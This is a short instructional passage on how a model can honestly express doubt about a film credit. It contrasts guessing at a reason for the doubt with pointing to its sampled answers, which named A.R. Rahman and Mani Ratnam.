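**Whether to give a reason.** Rahman composed the film's music, so the model may have confused two of its credits. But that is a guess, and a model that offered it could be inventing an explanation for its doubt. The model can more safely point to its sampled answers, which did give different names. It could reply, "I'm not sure. It may have been A.R. Rahman or Mani Ratnam, so check the film's credits." This tells the user what is in doubt and where to look, and it includes a right answer that the original reply left out.
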